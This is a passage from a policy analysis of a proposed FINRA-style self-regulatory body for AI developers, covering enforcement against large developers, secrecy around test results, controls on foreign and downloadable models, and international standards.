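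Expelling a member is also harder when there are so few. FINRA can close a small broker without much disruption, but shutting down a leading AI developer could stop work at thousands of businesses. Browser makers gave Symantec's customers more than a year to switch, largely to avoid similar disruption. Temporary limits on a single model would be a more credible threat than a ban on the whole company.

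The tests may produce dangerous secrets, such as a working method for attacking a power grid. The Council on Foreign Relations article points out that FINRA's examinations have never produced such secrets, and that a body with early access to every leading model would be a major target for spies. Several competing regulators would give spies more places to break into. Secrecy would also make it harder for the public to tell whether a regulator was doing its job.

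### Foreign and downloadable models

Railway cars and boilers were expensive to copy, but anyone with enough computing power can run an AI model once its weights are public. Thomas would bar cloud companies and resellers from offering a foreign model to American customers until the SRO had certified it. Foreign developers would have no vote on the rules. The supervising agency would keep a register of downloadable models that had passed its tests, and a company that used one would have to declare that it had not weakened the model's safeguards.

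Thomas accepts that a determined user could avoid these controls, but argues that they would reach most business use, which accounts for much of the risk. This is plausible for accidents at large companies, but the controls seem less likely to stop someone who wants to build a biological weapon, since that person would have a strong reason to run the model privately.

Strict American rules could also drive customers to foreign developers. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled more expensive American models, and Claims Journal reports that Sacks blamed this partly on Americans who wanted government approval of AI models. Thomas's rules would treat American and foreign models alike inside the United States, but they could put American developers at a disadvantage in other countries, where foreign competitors would not have to wait for the tests.

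Kahn notes that American rules would not cover models that foreign governments build for their own armed forces. Allies may also be reluctant to let a body funded by American companies set international standards. Thomas and Google eventually want each country to test its own companies' models and accept other countries' results. Countries would then rely on tests they had not run, as many did when they accepted the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX.
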